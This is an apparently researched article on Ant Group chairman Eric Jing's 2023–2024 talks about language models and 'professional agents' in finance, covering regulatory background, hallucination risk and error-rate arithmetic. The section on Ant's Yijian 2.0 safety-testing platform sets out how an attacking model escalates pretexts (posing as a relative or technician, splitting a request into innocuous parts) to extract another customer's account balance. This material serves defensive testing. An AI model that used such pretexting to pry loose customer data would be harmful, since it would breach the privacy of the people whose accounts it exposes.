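# Eric Jing on AI in Finance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2023–2024

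## Eric Jing, Ant Group and the problem of using language models in finance

Eric Jing (Jing Xiandong, 井贤栋) is the chairman of Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company that runs the payment app Alipay. In 2023 and 2024, when he was also its chief executive, he spoke in Shanghai about using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in fields such as finance and medicine, where mistakes can have serious consequences. A Shanghai newspaper reported his July 2024 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a large annual event with government backing. His best-documented remarks of 2023 are from the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, an annual September technology and finance conference with close ties to Ant. There seems to be no press report of a speech by Jing at the 2023 WAIC.

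### Jing's career

Jing came to AI from corporate finance. He earned an engineering degree from the economics and management college of Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 1994 and an MBA from the University of Minnesota in 2005, according to his Singapore FinTech Festival speaker profile, *Eric Jing*. The World Bank's *Eric Jing* lists management posts at Swire Coca-Cola. He was also chief financial officer of Pepsi's Guangzhou beverage company from 2004 to 2006. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that Jack Ma co-founded, hired him in 2007 as a senior finance director. He became chief financial officer of Alipay in September 2009, chief operating officer of Ant in October 2014 and president in June 2015, according to the Boao Forum for Asia's *Eric JING President* (2016).

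He then served as chief executive twice, from October 2016 to December 2019 and from March 2021 to February 2025. He has been chairman since April 2018. When the authorities stopped Ant's share sale in November 2020, Simon Hu was chief executive and Jing was executive chairman. Jing returned as chief executive four months later and stayed through most of the restructuring that followed. When he talked about AI in 2023 and 2024, he was therefore both running the company day to day and chairing its board.

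On 8 December 2024, Ant's twentieth anniversary, Jing told staff by email that Cyril Han (Han Xinyi), the president and chief financial officer, would succeed him on 1 March 2025. *Ant President Cyril Han to Take CEO Role at Chinese Fintech Giant* (Chen, 2024) quotes him as saying of the younger managers that "they know the future better". Jing kept real authority. Han would still report to him and to the board, according to The Standard's *Jack Ma celebrates Ants 20th anniversary*. Liu (2025) reports in Caixin that Jing also chairs Ant International, the overseas business, which got its own board in March 2024. Han chairs Ant Digital Technologies, the unit that sells AI systems to financial firms.

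After a renewal in June 2026, Ant's board has nine members, more than half of them independent directors, according to *白重恩、何小鹏、曾顺福出任蚂蚁集团独董* (2026) from the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻). Jing was still chairman on 1 December 2026, when he met Li Lecheng, the Communist Party secretary of Anhui province. Li asked for closer cooperation in financial services and in uses of AI for health, rural development and employment, according to *安徽省委书记李乐成与蚂蚁科技集团董事长井贤栋举行工作会谈* (2026) from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Jing promised more investment in the province.

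### Ant's business and its regulators

Alibaba created Alipay in 2004 and still owns a third of Ant. Ant's core business is still payments, but it has added many other financial services. Alipay users can keep spare cash in Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund, pay for shopping on credit through Huabei, borrow through Jiebei, and buy insurance and investment products. In the 2020 share prospectus, quoted in ABS-CBN's *What is Jack Ma’s Ant Group and how does it make money?*, Jing said the aim was to "enable ordinary people to enjoy the same financial services as the bank CEO".

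Ant and the Chinese state have disagreed over whether all this makes Ant a technology company or a financial one. In 2017 Jing told the business magazine Caijing that Ant held financial licences so that it could test its technology, and that it would later offer the refined technology to others in the industry. *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕* (财经杂志, August 2026) recounts the interview alongside Ant's slogan of the time, which was that Ant would do the "tech" and help financial institutions do the "fin". Regulators were less persuaded by the distinction. Pan Gongsheng, then a deputy governor of the central bank, said in April 2021 that platforms should not use technology as a "protective coat" for breaking the rules, and that every financial service needs a licence. Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) has his statement in English.

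By then the dispute had already stopped Ant's stock market debut. Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $37 billion, in what would have been the world's largest initial public offering. Two days before that date, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing there. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives two grounds. Regulators had summoned Ant's controller, executive chairman and chief executive to a joint interview, and the regulatory environment for financial technology had changed, so Ant might no longer qualify to list. The Hong Kong listing was suspended as well. The board list in Ant Group's *Suspension of the H Share Listing* confirms that Jing was the executive chairman, and so among those summoned.

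Four financial regulators called Ant in again that December. Pan set out their complaints in the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*: poor corporate governance, defiance of compliance requirements, regulatory arbitrage (arranging a business so that it falls under the lightest rules), the exclusion of rivals, and harm to consumers. The programme of repairs that Pan described in April 2021 went deep into the products:

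- Ant had to cut the improper links between Alipay and its lending products, and to stop embedding credit in payments.
- It had to run its credit-reporting business under the law and collect personal information only in ways that were "legal, minimal and necessary".
- It had to apply to become a financial holding company, which would put all its financial activities under supervision.
- It had to improve its governance, correct illegal practices in credit, insurance and wealth management, and bring down high leverage.
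- It had to manage the liquidity risk of its main fund products, and shrink Yu'e Bao.

The overhaul ended on 7 July 2023 with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million). The authorities cited breaches of laws on corporate governance and consumer protection, among others. Xu (2023), in *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M*, reports that they also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which members shared one another's medical costs, and to compensate its users. Fan (2023), in *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations*, quotes the regulators as saying that they would now move to "normal supervision". Earlier that year Ant had ended Jack Ma's control by changing its voting rights so that no shareholder controlled the company.

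Ant's valuation fell from 2.1 trillion yuan on the eve of its failed listing to 567.1 billion in 2023, according to Caijing. Caijing also reports that Ant began its "AI First" strategy in 2023 and spent almost 80 billion yuan on technology over the three years to 2025. Chen's Bloomberg article *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (2024) reports that Ant was counting on AI to revive its profit growth. Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026) attributes the drop in quarterly profit to spending on AI and health care, along with a fall in the value of some investments.

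Jing had two reasons to talk about reliable AI in these years. Ant needed a new source of growth, and it needed to show the authorities that it had changed. His statements may well have been sincere, but they also served both needs, so what Ant later built is a better test of them than their wording.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Conference

WAIC has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. The Chinese government backs it, and the city uses it to promote its AI industry. Yuan (2025) calls it Shanghai's "branded event" in the China Daily article *World-Class Platform for AI Cooperation and Exchange*. Speakers have included Turing Award winners, officials of United Nations bodies, investors and company heads. Jack Ma debated Elon Musk there in 2019. In 2024, the year of Jing's speech, the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the name and released a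 declaration on the subject at the opening ceremony.

The conference includes a trade fair as well as diplomacy. According to Yuan, the 2025 edition had more than 800 exhibitors, including Ant, and a matchmaking service for over 100 groups of buyers. Governments organised more than ten forums there, and AI in finance was one of the conference's topics. Banks looking for suppliers and officials who influence financial policy can both attend.

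A company head speaking at the conference has to address both banks and officials. A bank takes a promise that an AI system will be reliable as a sales argument, while an official takes it as a commitment about how the company will behave. When Ant made that promise in July 2024, it had paid one of the largest fines in the history of China's internet industry just a year earlier. Speeches for such an audience tend to stress responsibility and national usefulness and say little about failure rates.

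### Language models, agents and hallucination

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers. It answers a question by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment of text. These systems are useful because the likely answer is usually true, but the basic procedure does not check figures against a contract or an account.

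A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose a customer asks what it costs to sell a certain fund within a month. If most funds of that type charge 0.5% but this one charges 1.5%, a model may well answer 0.5%, fluently and confidently. Engineers can make such errors rarer by having the system fetch the fund's documents before it answers, but it can still fetch an old version or misread the right one.

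An agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Wu Minzhi, the president of Alipay's business group, described the shift to agents in November 2026 as AI moving "from being able to converse to getting things done", in a speech covered by ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026). The shift makes mistakes more serious for a payment company, because an agent can complete a wrong transfer, whereas a customer may still catch a chatbot's wrong answer. In 2024, Jing proposed "professional agents", which have the knowledge and decision procedures of a single field.

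A hypothetical example shows why language models used in finance need very low error rates. An assistant that answers one million questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong gives 20,000 wrong answers a day. If the questions are about films and recipes, these errors harm hardly anyone. But if they are about loans, funds and insurance, and one wrong answer in twenty leads a customer to act on it at an average cost of 500 yuan, then 1,000 people lose a total of 500,000 yuan every day. Reducing the wrong answers to ten a day would require an error rate of 0.001%, two thousand times lower.

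At the same 2% error rate, a customer who asks 50 questions a year has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent. An agent that needs ten steps to finish a task, with a 2% risk of error at each, will go wrong in about 18% of its tasks unless something catches the mistake.

Human advisers also make mistakes, and many of the people who would use such an assistant have no adviser at all. For them, the "ordinary people" of Jing's prospectus, a system that is right 98% of the time could be much better than guessing. This is a good argument for using the technology somewhere in finance, but a weaker one for accepting the 2% of answers that are wrong. One adviser's misunderstanding affects that adviser's clients, whereas a model that has the fee on a popular fund wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks. Customers are also poorly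 placed to notice the error, since they asked because they didn't know. How much error is acceptable depends on the question. Some imprecision is tolerable in an explanation of what a bond is, but not in advice to sell one.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Companies that sell AI for finance often describe it as trustworthy, which can mean three different things. The most obvious is accuracy, meaning that the system's statements are true and its calculations are correct. The evidence for this is an error rate, preferably on real customers' questions, since a model can do well on an exam and badly on the muddled questions people actually ask about their money.

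"Trustworthy" can also mean that customers' records do not leak, the company uses them only for proper purposes, and outsiders cannot trick the software into revealing an account or moving money. The relevant evidence is security audits and breach records, not test scores. Regulators' demands of Ant in December 2020 included protecting the privacy of personal data.

The remaining sense is compliance with financial rules. A compliant provider holds the right licence, recommends only what it is allowed to recommend, and separates the businesses that the law requires it to separate. Regulators judge this through licences, inspections and penalties. Ant's troubles were mostly with this kind of compliance.

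A system can have any one of these properties and lack the others. A licensed adviser's chatbot with excellent security may still quote the wrong fee. An accurate model may send customers' salary data to a contractor who has no right to see it. An assistant in a payment app might answer a question about a purchase by offering a loan. Even if every figure in the offer were correct and every record safe, this would come close to the practice of embedding credit in payments, which regulators made Ant stop in 2021.

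## What Jing and Ant said in Shanghai in 2023

Elon Musk and Hu Houkun, the rotating chairman of Huawei, both spoke when WAIC opened on 6 July 2023. Jing apparently did not, and a search under his Chinese name, 井贤栋, found no report of him speaking at any point in the conference. Wang's (2023) China Securities Journal report on the opening day, *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, mentions neither Jing nor Ant. Huanqiu (2023) names several scientists who took part, including the Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Andrew Yao (姚期智). The speakers named in Tsinghua University's announcement of a forum on blockchain and finance the next day, a topic that would have suited Jing, are academics and people from other companies.

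Ant sent other executives. Li's *WAIC聚焦产业数据价值化* (2023) reports that Yu Hu, a vice president of Ant's digital technology arm, talked about ways to measure the quality and value of data. Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023) quotes Geoff Jiang (Jiang Guofei), a senior vice president, on what blockchain and privacy technology could do for industry.

Jing may have given a talk that nobody reported, since newspapers name only some of the speakers at a conference of this size. That isn't likely, though, because his speeches usually made the news. One he gave in Shanghai that September was reported, and Cao's *Ant Group's chairman puts his faith in global expansion* covered another in Singapore later in the year. Jing may also have had a reason to stay away, because the authorities announced Ant's fine on 7 July, the second day of WAIC. No source connects the fine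 to whether Jing attended.

### Yijian 2.0

On the day of the fine, Ant and Tsinghua University released Yijian 2.0 (蚁鉴2.0), a platform for testing the safety of AI systems, at a WAIC forum on trustworthy AI. The fullest account is Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0”* (2023). Its description of the platform comes from Ant.

The platform uses one generative model to attack another. The attacking model imitates criminals and writes a very large number of prompts meant to lure the other model into harmful answers. Yijian checks the answers for hundreds of risks in data security, content security and ethics, such as leaks of personal information, help with crimes, discrimination, and breaches of ideological rules. The developers then get a report of the weaknesses so they can fix them and test again.

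Suppose a bank wants to test a customer assistant. The attacking model might ask outright for another customer's balance. If the assistant refuses, the attacker can claim to be that customer's daughter, then pose as a technician checking the database, and then split the request into five innocent-looking questions. A human tester could do the same, but would need weeks to try what a program can try overnight. A fixed list of forbidden questions would take even less time to run, but developers can train a model to refuse exactly the questions on the list.

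Li Junkui, the head of technology in Ant's security division, called large generative models a "deep black box" and compared Yijian to a hacker who looks for faults around the clock. He also compared the two models to an examiner and an athlete, who both get better as they compete.

Ant made three tools free to developers everywhere. One runs the attacks on generative models just described. Another tests robustness, meaning whether a system still works when someone tampers with its input. The third grades the explanations an AI system gives, such as its reasons for turning down a loan, on seven dimensions, including completeness, accuracy and stability, with more than 20 indicators. Developers connect their model through a programming interface and don't have to write tests. Robustness testing was the oldest of these functions. Ant, Tsinghua and the China Academy of Information and Communications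 Technology, a state research institute, had launched it at an earlier WAIC, according to Help Net Security's *Ant Group supports industrial collaborations in the digital economy*.

There is little evidence of how well Yijian 2.0 worked. Ant called it the first platform of its kind in industrial use to cover all types of data, and said it drew on nearly ten years of work and more than 1,000 patents. WAIC's organisers chose it as an exhibition highlight. Ant also published a white paper on trustworthy AI with Tsinghua and the state institute, and joined them and others in a public appeal for safe and transparent generative AI. This shows effort and good connections, but Huanqiu's report doesn't include the share of known weaknesses that Yijian finds, its false alarm rate, or a comparison with human testers. Ant could easily have designed a convincing test by planting 100 flaws in a model,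 having Yijian and a team of outside experts look for them, and publishing both scores.

Even if a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An assistant that answers a million questions a day could still fail 300 of them. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble what real people will ask. An attacking model may not produce the tricks that criminals will invent next year, and if it was trained on much the same text as the model it is testing, the two may have the same weaknesses.

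The bigger limitation for finance is that Yijian's three classes of risk leave out the accuracy of ordinary answers, though they cover the safety of customers' data and part of compliance. Yijian was a sensible tool for a real problem, but it did little about the errors that make language models risky as financial advisers.

### Jing's speech at the Inclusion Conference

Jing spoke about AI on Thursday 7 September 2023, on the main stage of the Inclusion Conference on the Bund. The conference was a friendly setting for Ant, which hosted the first edition in 2020, according to the Hangzhou government (2020). Ganhuoku, an events trade site, lists Ant as the client for the 2023 exhibition. Shanghai's financial regulatory bureau and the Huangpu district government supported the conference.

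No full transcript of the speech seems to be available. *Ant Group pivots on self-developed LLMs* (Peng, 2023), a short English article from Jiemian, gives the best summary of the speech's argument but paraphrases Jing throughout. South China Morning Post's *CEO of fintech giant Ant Group pledges support for digital yuan*, which relied on Chinese media reports, quotes two sentences from him on AI.

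Jing compared language models with the iPhone, arguing that they would transform AI as the iPhone had transformed the smartphone business. Like a phone, a language model is a general product on which other companies can build. The comparison was not new by then, as Huanqiu's report on the WAIC opening in July had already called this AI's "iPhone moment". It also leaves out a difference that matters in finance, which is that a language model, unlike a typical phone app, can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

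He expected the first effects to be on jobs. "It's like throwing a stone into a pool," he said, and the first wave was the replacement of customer operations, marketing and sales. According to Peng, he said this would happen gradually. Neither article records what he thought the later waves would be, how many jobs he had in mind, or whether he meant Ant's own staff. The claim was plausible because these jobs consist largely of writing and talking, but in finance, mistakes in them go straight to the customer. If an automated salesperson misstates the risk of a fund, the customer may buy it on that basis, whereas a colleague may notice that a back-office program has misread a contract before the error has any effect.

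Other speakers that day were more interested in such mistakes. The computer scientist Michael Jordan said that ChatGPT cannot tell a user how sure it is of its answers, whereas people are good at communicating uncertainty, according to Wenhui Daily's report on the first day. This is a serious defect in a financial adviser, because a customer needs to know when to get a second opinion. He Jifeng (何积丰), a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared using large models to living in a dark forest full of risks that nobody can see clearly. Jing does not discuss false answers, error rates or the special demands of finance in any of the reports of his speech, though he may have done so in passages that journalists left out.

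#### Privacy technology, blockchain and the digital yuan

The risks Jing did address were about data. He predicted that AI would increase demand for privacy-preserving computation as people became more aware of privacy and companies more careful about security rules. The term covers several methods that let organisations analyse their combined data without showing it to one another.

One such method is secret sharing. Suppose three lenders want to know how much a customer owes in total, and the customer owes them 20,000, 30,000 and 10,000 yuan. Each lender splits its figure at random into three parts, some of which may be negative, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 60,000 yuan, the customer's total debt, but no lender has revealed its own figure.

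These methods are useful for AI because banks hold information that would make a model much better at judging loans or spotting fraud, but the law limits what they can share. Ant, whose handling of personal data regulators had criticised, had a particular interest in them. The methods keep the inputs private but don't check that they are correct. If one lender enters 3,000 instead of 30,000, the total is wrong, and the error is harder to find because nobody can see the individual figures.

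Jing gave blockchain, a record of transactions that several parties keep jointly, a supporting role. He expected advances in it to help the spread of digital currencies, above all the e-CNY, or digital yuan, which China's central bank has been testing since the end of 2019. He said that the e-CNY could do for dealings between companies what mobile payments had done for consumers. He valued it mainly because it is programmable. For example, a factory could order steel on terms recorded on a blockchain, and the payment would go through automatically once the record showed that the steel had arrived. Jing wanted to link the blockchain that records the business with the one that handles the payment. This would take development work because the digital yuan does not run on a blockchain, as the South China Morning Post article points out.

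This part of the speech was probably partly political. The digital yuan is a state-run alternative to private payment apps such as Alipay. Earlier that week Mu Changchun, the head of the central bank's digital currency institute, had said that Alipay and WeChat Pay should adopt common QR codes for it. By praising the currency two months after the fine, Jing told the central bank that Ant would cooperate. He may also have seen a business opportunity in the currency.

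#### Ant's plans

Jing said that Ant would develop its own language models, from general "foundation" models to versions for particular industries. Xu Peng, an Ant vice president, told Anue, a Chinese-language financial news service, that Ant would build two kinds of foundation model, one for language and one that also handles images. Ant would build models for security, finance and services on top of these, and use those models in its products.

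The reasoning behind the industry models was common in China that summer. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, had said at WAIC that a general model can solve 70% to 80% of the problems in a hundred different settings but may not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them (Wenhui Daily, 2023). In finance, most of the difficulty is in the remaining 20% to 30%. The argument for building the foundation model too is that a company can then inspect and retrain every layer when something goes wrong or a rule changes. But this costs far more than adapting somebody else's model, and it doesn't by itself make the result more accurate.

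### How the press covered the two conferences

Only a few outlets reported what Jing said. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, put the digital yuan in its headline and mentioned AI near the end. Peng's article is about AI but has no direct quotations. Anue has one sentence, in the middle of a story about Ant's products, in which Jing says large models are more than a new technology and can set off worldwide change. The story doesn't indicate when he said it.

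The products got much more attention. On Friday 8 September, the day after Jing's speech, Ant launched a language model for finance and two assistants that use it. Ant Group (2023) issued a press release in English. Caixin Global covered the launch in a Bloomberg story, *Ant Unveils AI Language Model for Wealth Management and Insurance* (2023), and South China Morning Post in *Chinese fintech giant Ant Group unveils own AI large language model* (2023). In Shanghai, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) described the model for Wenhui Daily alongside rivals from companies such as Du Xiaoman. TelecomTV's *Ant Group’s AI efforts build on its fintech heritage* (2023) pictures Wang Xiaohang, who led the model's development. Claims about the model in these stories should therefore be attributed to Ant or to Wang and his colleagues, not to Jing.

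The two conferences are easy to confuse. Both took place in Shanghai within ten weeks of each other, on land used for the 2010 World Expo, and Ant released an AI product on the second day of each. WAIC also had a branch venue on the West Bund. CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023) quotes He Jifeng on trustworthy AI at WAIC in July, and he gave the warning about the dark forest at the Bund in September. Geoff Jiang of Ant also spoke at both, and his surname in English differs from Jing's by one letter.

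| | WAIC 2023 | Inclusion Conference on the Bund 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 6 July | 7 September |
| Ant's main AI release | Yijian 2.0, a safety-testing platform (7 July) | A language model for finance (8 September) |
| Ant speakers in the press | Yu Hu, Li Junkui, Geoff Jiang | Eric Jing, Geoff Jiang, Wang Xiaohang and others |
| Reported speech by Jing | None found | 7 September |

The Bund Summit, a third event with a similar name, is where Jack Ma accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality in October 2020, shortly before regulators stopped Ant's share sale.

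## The July 2024 speech on professional agents

Ten months after his speech at the Bund, Jing spoke at WAIC itself. He argued that general-purpose language models were not ready for fields like finance, and that "professional agents", each built for a single field, could make up for what those models lacked. No transcript seems to be available, so this account relies on two articles in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily: a short passage by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) on 5 July and a fuller report on 6 July.

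Jing almost certainly gave the speech on 4 July 2024, though neither article dates it. WAIC opened that day, and Xu and colleagues quoted him in the next morning's paper. The 6 July report gives his views right after those of Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, who spoke at the main forum on industrial development. Sina Tech's *'Super capable' applications are more important than 'super applications'* (2024) puts Li's speech on the evening of 4 July. Wenhui Daily doesn't explicitly place Jing at the same forum, but it names no other venue for him.

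### What general models lack

Jing was talking about "rigorous industries" (严谨产业), Ant's term for high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare. According to Xu and colleagues, he said that general models have too little specialist knowledge for these fields, cannot handle complex decisions, and converse with users without collaborating effectively. The 6 July report attributes the same three criticisms to the industry as a whole, so Jing may have been repeating a common view and adding only the remedy himself.

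In a hypothetical example that is not Jing's, a woman has paid 50,000 yuan in premiums for a savings policy that would also pay her family 100,000 yuan if she died. She asks an assistant in a payment app whether to surrender the policy (cancel it for its cash value) and put the money into a fund.

The facts she needs are in her contract. Suppose the insurer would pay her 44,000 yuan today and guarantees 55,000 if she waits five years. The fund would then have to earn about 4.6% a year after fees to match the policy. A general model trained on a lot of text about insurance, but without access to this contract, may base its calculation on her getting her 50,000 yuan back. The fund would then need to earn only 1.9% a year, which makes surrendering look like an easy choice.

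She needs more than the right figures to decide. The insurer guarantees its 55,000 yuan, while the fund could lose money. Surrendering the policy would end her life cover, which she may be unable to replace if her health has worsened. If she only wants cash for school fees, she might do better to borrow against the policy. A good adviser would ask about all this before giving an opinion, but a model may just answer the question as she put it.

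Suppose she decides to switch. The insurer has to cancel the policy, the fund company has to check that the fund suits her risk tolerance, and a payment system has to move the money. If the insurer cancels first and the fund company then turns her down, she loses her cover and can't buy the fund. An assistant might describe each step correctly but be unable to get the companies to act in the right order.

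### The knowledge engine and the decision framework

Citing Ant's own practice, Jing said that professional agents could solve these problems. To supply the missing knowledge, Ant and its partners had built a large "professional knowledge engine", which gives models what he called "professional textbooks". Wenhui Daily reports that this was meant to give a model an expert's level of knowledge.

The comparison with textbooks suggests that the model learns a field during training. An engine could also look facts up when a customer asks. Wenhui Daily doesn't specify which Jing meant, but Ant was working on both. AntTech's *AI Large Model Technology Exploration and Application Forum (CNCC2024)* (2024), a notice for an event that October, lists a talk by Ant's Zhang Zhiqiang on adding structured knowledge to models in training, in prompts and through retrieval. An Ant project description from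 December, published by China Daily (2024), mentions a "Knowledge Decision Engine" that uses knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. A graph might link a policy to its insurer, its cash value in each year and its rules on loans, so that a program can follow the links to the exact figure.

A model could learn from textbooks that surrendering a policy early usually costs money, but it would have to look up the woman's contract to find the 44,000 yuan. Looking things up also works better for facts that change, such as fees, because a company can correct a record much faster than it can retrain a model.

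For complex decisions, Ant and technical experts from the industry had proposed an "expert-level decision framework", in which an agent draws on the way human experts think. Wenhui Daily doesn't list the steps, but for the insurance question, an agent might find out what the money is for, get the figures from the contract, compare the choices in good and bad markets, and check what the customer would lose before making a recommendation.

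Developers could write such steps down as rules or train a model to follow them. Shi Bin of Xi'an Jiaotong University was to present one training method, a "bootstrapped" chain of thought for specialised fields, at the October forum. In the usual form of this technique, a model writes out its reasoning on practice questions, and developers train it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. This suits calculations such as the 4.6% above, but is less suited to advice, because nobody will know for years whether the woman should have switched, and a bad decision can turn out well by luck.

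### How agents would collaborate

Wenhui Daily's 6 July report doesn't include a solution to the problem of collaboration. The earlier article comes closest, with Xu and colleagues reporting that Ant had chosen to build an "ecosystem" of professional agents. Jing said that "deep connection" between these agents would let AI improve services by a generation, as the internet had done. He seems to have meant that separate agents for insurance, funds, medicine and other fields would pass work to one another.

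Gu Jinjie, who ran Ant's large-model applications, was more specific at another WAIC forum on 5 July. According to AntTech's *Ant Group's Alipay Smart Assistant and Other AI Applications* (2024), a summary of an Ant post, he said Alipay's assistant would become the entry point to the ecosystem, letting users reach specialised agents in finance, healthcare and other fields through a single conversation. The woman with the policy would talk only to the assistant, which would consult an insurance agent and a fund agent for her.

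This arrangement would save her from explaining herself twice, but somebody would still have to decide which agent acts first, what each may do without asking her, and what happens if one fails halfway. As a simple example of the difficulty, Gu told Xu and colleagues that when a user says "I want a cup of coffee", the model has to keep checking what kind the user likes. Cancelling an insurance policy involves many more such checks, and a mistake is more serious.

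Ant's account of the problem changed within months. The AntTech notice for October repeats Jing's list of shortcomings, but its discussion questions cover expert knowledge, expert reasoning and the interpretation of specialist language, not collaboration. In the December text in China Daily, the last item on the list has become "difficult end-to-end landing", meaning trouble getting a system into full practical use. Ant's remedy there is a platform for building specialised agents quickly. This may be useful, but agents that are quick to build don't necessarily work well together. Ant seems to have thought through collaboration less than the rest of its argument.

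### How well the argument holds up

Jing's strongest point was about knowledge. A model cannot learn the cash value of one customer's policy from general training, so even a far better model needs a reliable source for such facts.

When he spoke, he also had good evidence that models reasoned poorly. Several Chinese models had recently taken the national college entrance examination. According to Xinmin Evening News, they did quite well in Chinese and English but struggled even to pass mathematics. General models have become much better at mathematics since then, which weakens the case for a special framework to make up for poor reasoning. There is still a case for using one to enforce routine, because it can make an agent ask every customer about health and school fees, and a bank can check afterwards that it did.

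However, an agent that learns from human experts may also learn their sales habits, since many people who give financial advice earn commission on what they sell. Ant sells both insurance and funds through Alipay, so it could profit from the woman's switch even if she didn't benefit. A framework for such a business needs rules about conflicts of interest, but neither article mentions any.

Jing's reported remarks deal almost entirely with accuracy, which is only one of the meanings of "trustworthy" that matter in finance. The knowledge engine is supposed to get the facts right and the decision framework to get the reasoning right. But neither report gives an error rate, a test result or a comparison with human advisers to support the phrase "expert-level", and neither covers when an agent should admit that it doesn't know. Xu Li, the head of the AI company SenseTime, came closer to addressing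 that last point at the same conference. According to Xinmin Evening News, he said that a model need not do everything well, but that people need to know where it does badly. In finance, that knowledge would let a company send the difficult cases to a human.

The articles also report no remarks by Jing on security, regulation or the wider risks of AI. This is odd, given the conference's new emphasis on governance. In a commentary on 7 July, Wenhui Daily (2024) listed hallucination, forgery, privacy leaks and copyright among the technology's short-term risks. Xinmin Evening News (2024) reported a speech by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on an "AI 45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability. Privacy was also relevant to Ant's design, since the December text in China Daily describes an engine that draws on "trillions of user behaviors".

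Jing may have covered some of this in unreported parts of the speech, as the two articles together give him only a few sentences. He did raise such matters in a later keynote. Peking University BiMBA's *Digital Finance in Practice & Future Outlook* (2026), an article based on that keynote, reports that he called for regulatory guidance and for safeguards to prevent risk and protect consumers.

The most important omission is liability. Suppose the assistant tells the woman she will get 50,000 yuan, but she cancels the policy and receives 44,000. Ant runs the app, another company may have built the insurance agent, the insurer supplied the data, and she approved the transaction. Each could blame another. The "deep connection" Jing wanted makes blame harder to assign, because an error can pass through several agents before it reaches the customer.

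Ant's executives later addressed accountability. In April 2026 Yan Ying, the chief technology officer of Ant Digital Technologies, listed it among the "fault lines" of an economy of agents, according to the company's *The Agent Economy's Four Fault Lines Demand a Ground-Up Infrastructure Redesign* (2026). That September Ant Group (2026) stated that financial work depends on trustworthy sources, accurate calculations and "auditable outputs". An audit trail would show which agent got the cash value wrong, but it would not establish who owes the woman 6,000 yuan.

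### Robin Li and Zhang Peng

Robin Li also favoured agents, but he made them sound much easier to build. He told the forum that a foundation model without applications is worthless. He thought Chinese companies had wasted a great deal of computing power by rushing to build their own models, although this had helped China to catch up. According to Xinmin Evening News, he said that people could make a valuable agent by describing a workflow in plain words and adding a specialised knowledge base, and that this was simpler than making a web page had been in the internet era. He expected millions of agents, in finance and other fields.

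Li's evidence was mostly about speed and volume. A courier company had used Baidu's model to cut the time to place an order from over three minutes to 19 seconds. Baidu's agent for students choosing a university had answered more than two million questions a day at its peak. Neither figure measures how many of the answers were right, which matters much more when choosing a university than when sending a parcel.

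Jing and Li agreed that an agent needs specialised knowledge and a procedure to follow, but they disagreed about how much work it takes to provide them. Jing is more convincing about finance. A plain-language instruction such as "compare the policy with the fund and recommend the better one" leaves out the life cover, the school fees and anything else its author didn't think of. Each view also suited the speaker's business, because Baidu gains when many people build on its model and Ant gains if financial agents require expertise and partners that few companies have.

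Li also argued for closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, over open ones that anybody can download. He said open models don't benefit from outsiders' collaboration the way open-source code does. According to Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, he also argued that an open model needs more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to match a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Li accepted that open models were useful for research and teaching. Jing doesn't take a side in either Wenhui article. A bank might prefer an open model even at a higher cost, because it can run one on its own computers and keep customers' records there.

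Wenhui Daily presents Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, as disagreeing with Li about this, but the views it reports concern a different subject. Zhang said that large models are more than better tools and give machines a new, humanlike ability to think. He thought the main task was to make them more like people, who use sight and hearing as well as language to solve problems, so future models would have to handle several kinds of input.

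Zhang's approach relies on better general models, while Jing's relies on what a company builds around them. If Zhang was right, much of Ant's work on expert reasoning would eventually become unnecessary. A model like the one he described would help the woman with the policy, who could photograph her contract. But it would still need the insurer's current figures, and somebody would still have to get the insurer and the fund company to act in the right order.

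### How the press covered the speech

Hardly anyone reported what Jing said. Xinmin Evening News ran a long article on 5 July about the conference's speakers, including Robin Li, Xu Li and Zhang Ping'an of Huawei, but left Jing out. The China Securities Journal, a newspaper for investors, quoted Robin Li the same day but mentioned neither Jing nor Ant. This was little coverage for the head of one of China's best-known companies at an event that drew more than 300,000 visitors, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). Robin Li's remark about worthless models was probably easier to put in a headline than Jing's argument about domain knowledge.

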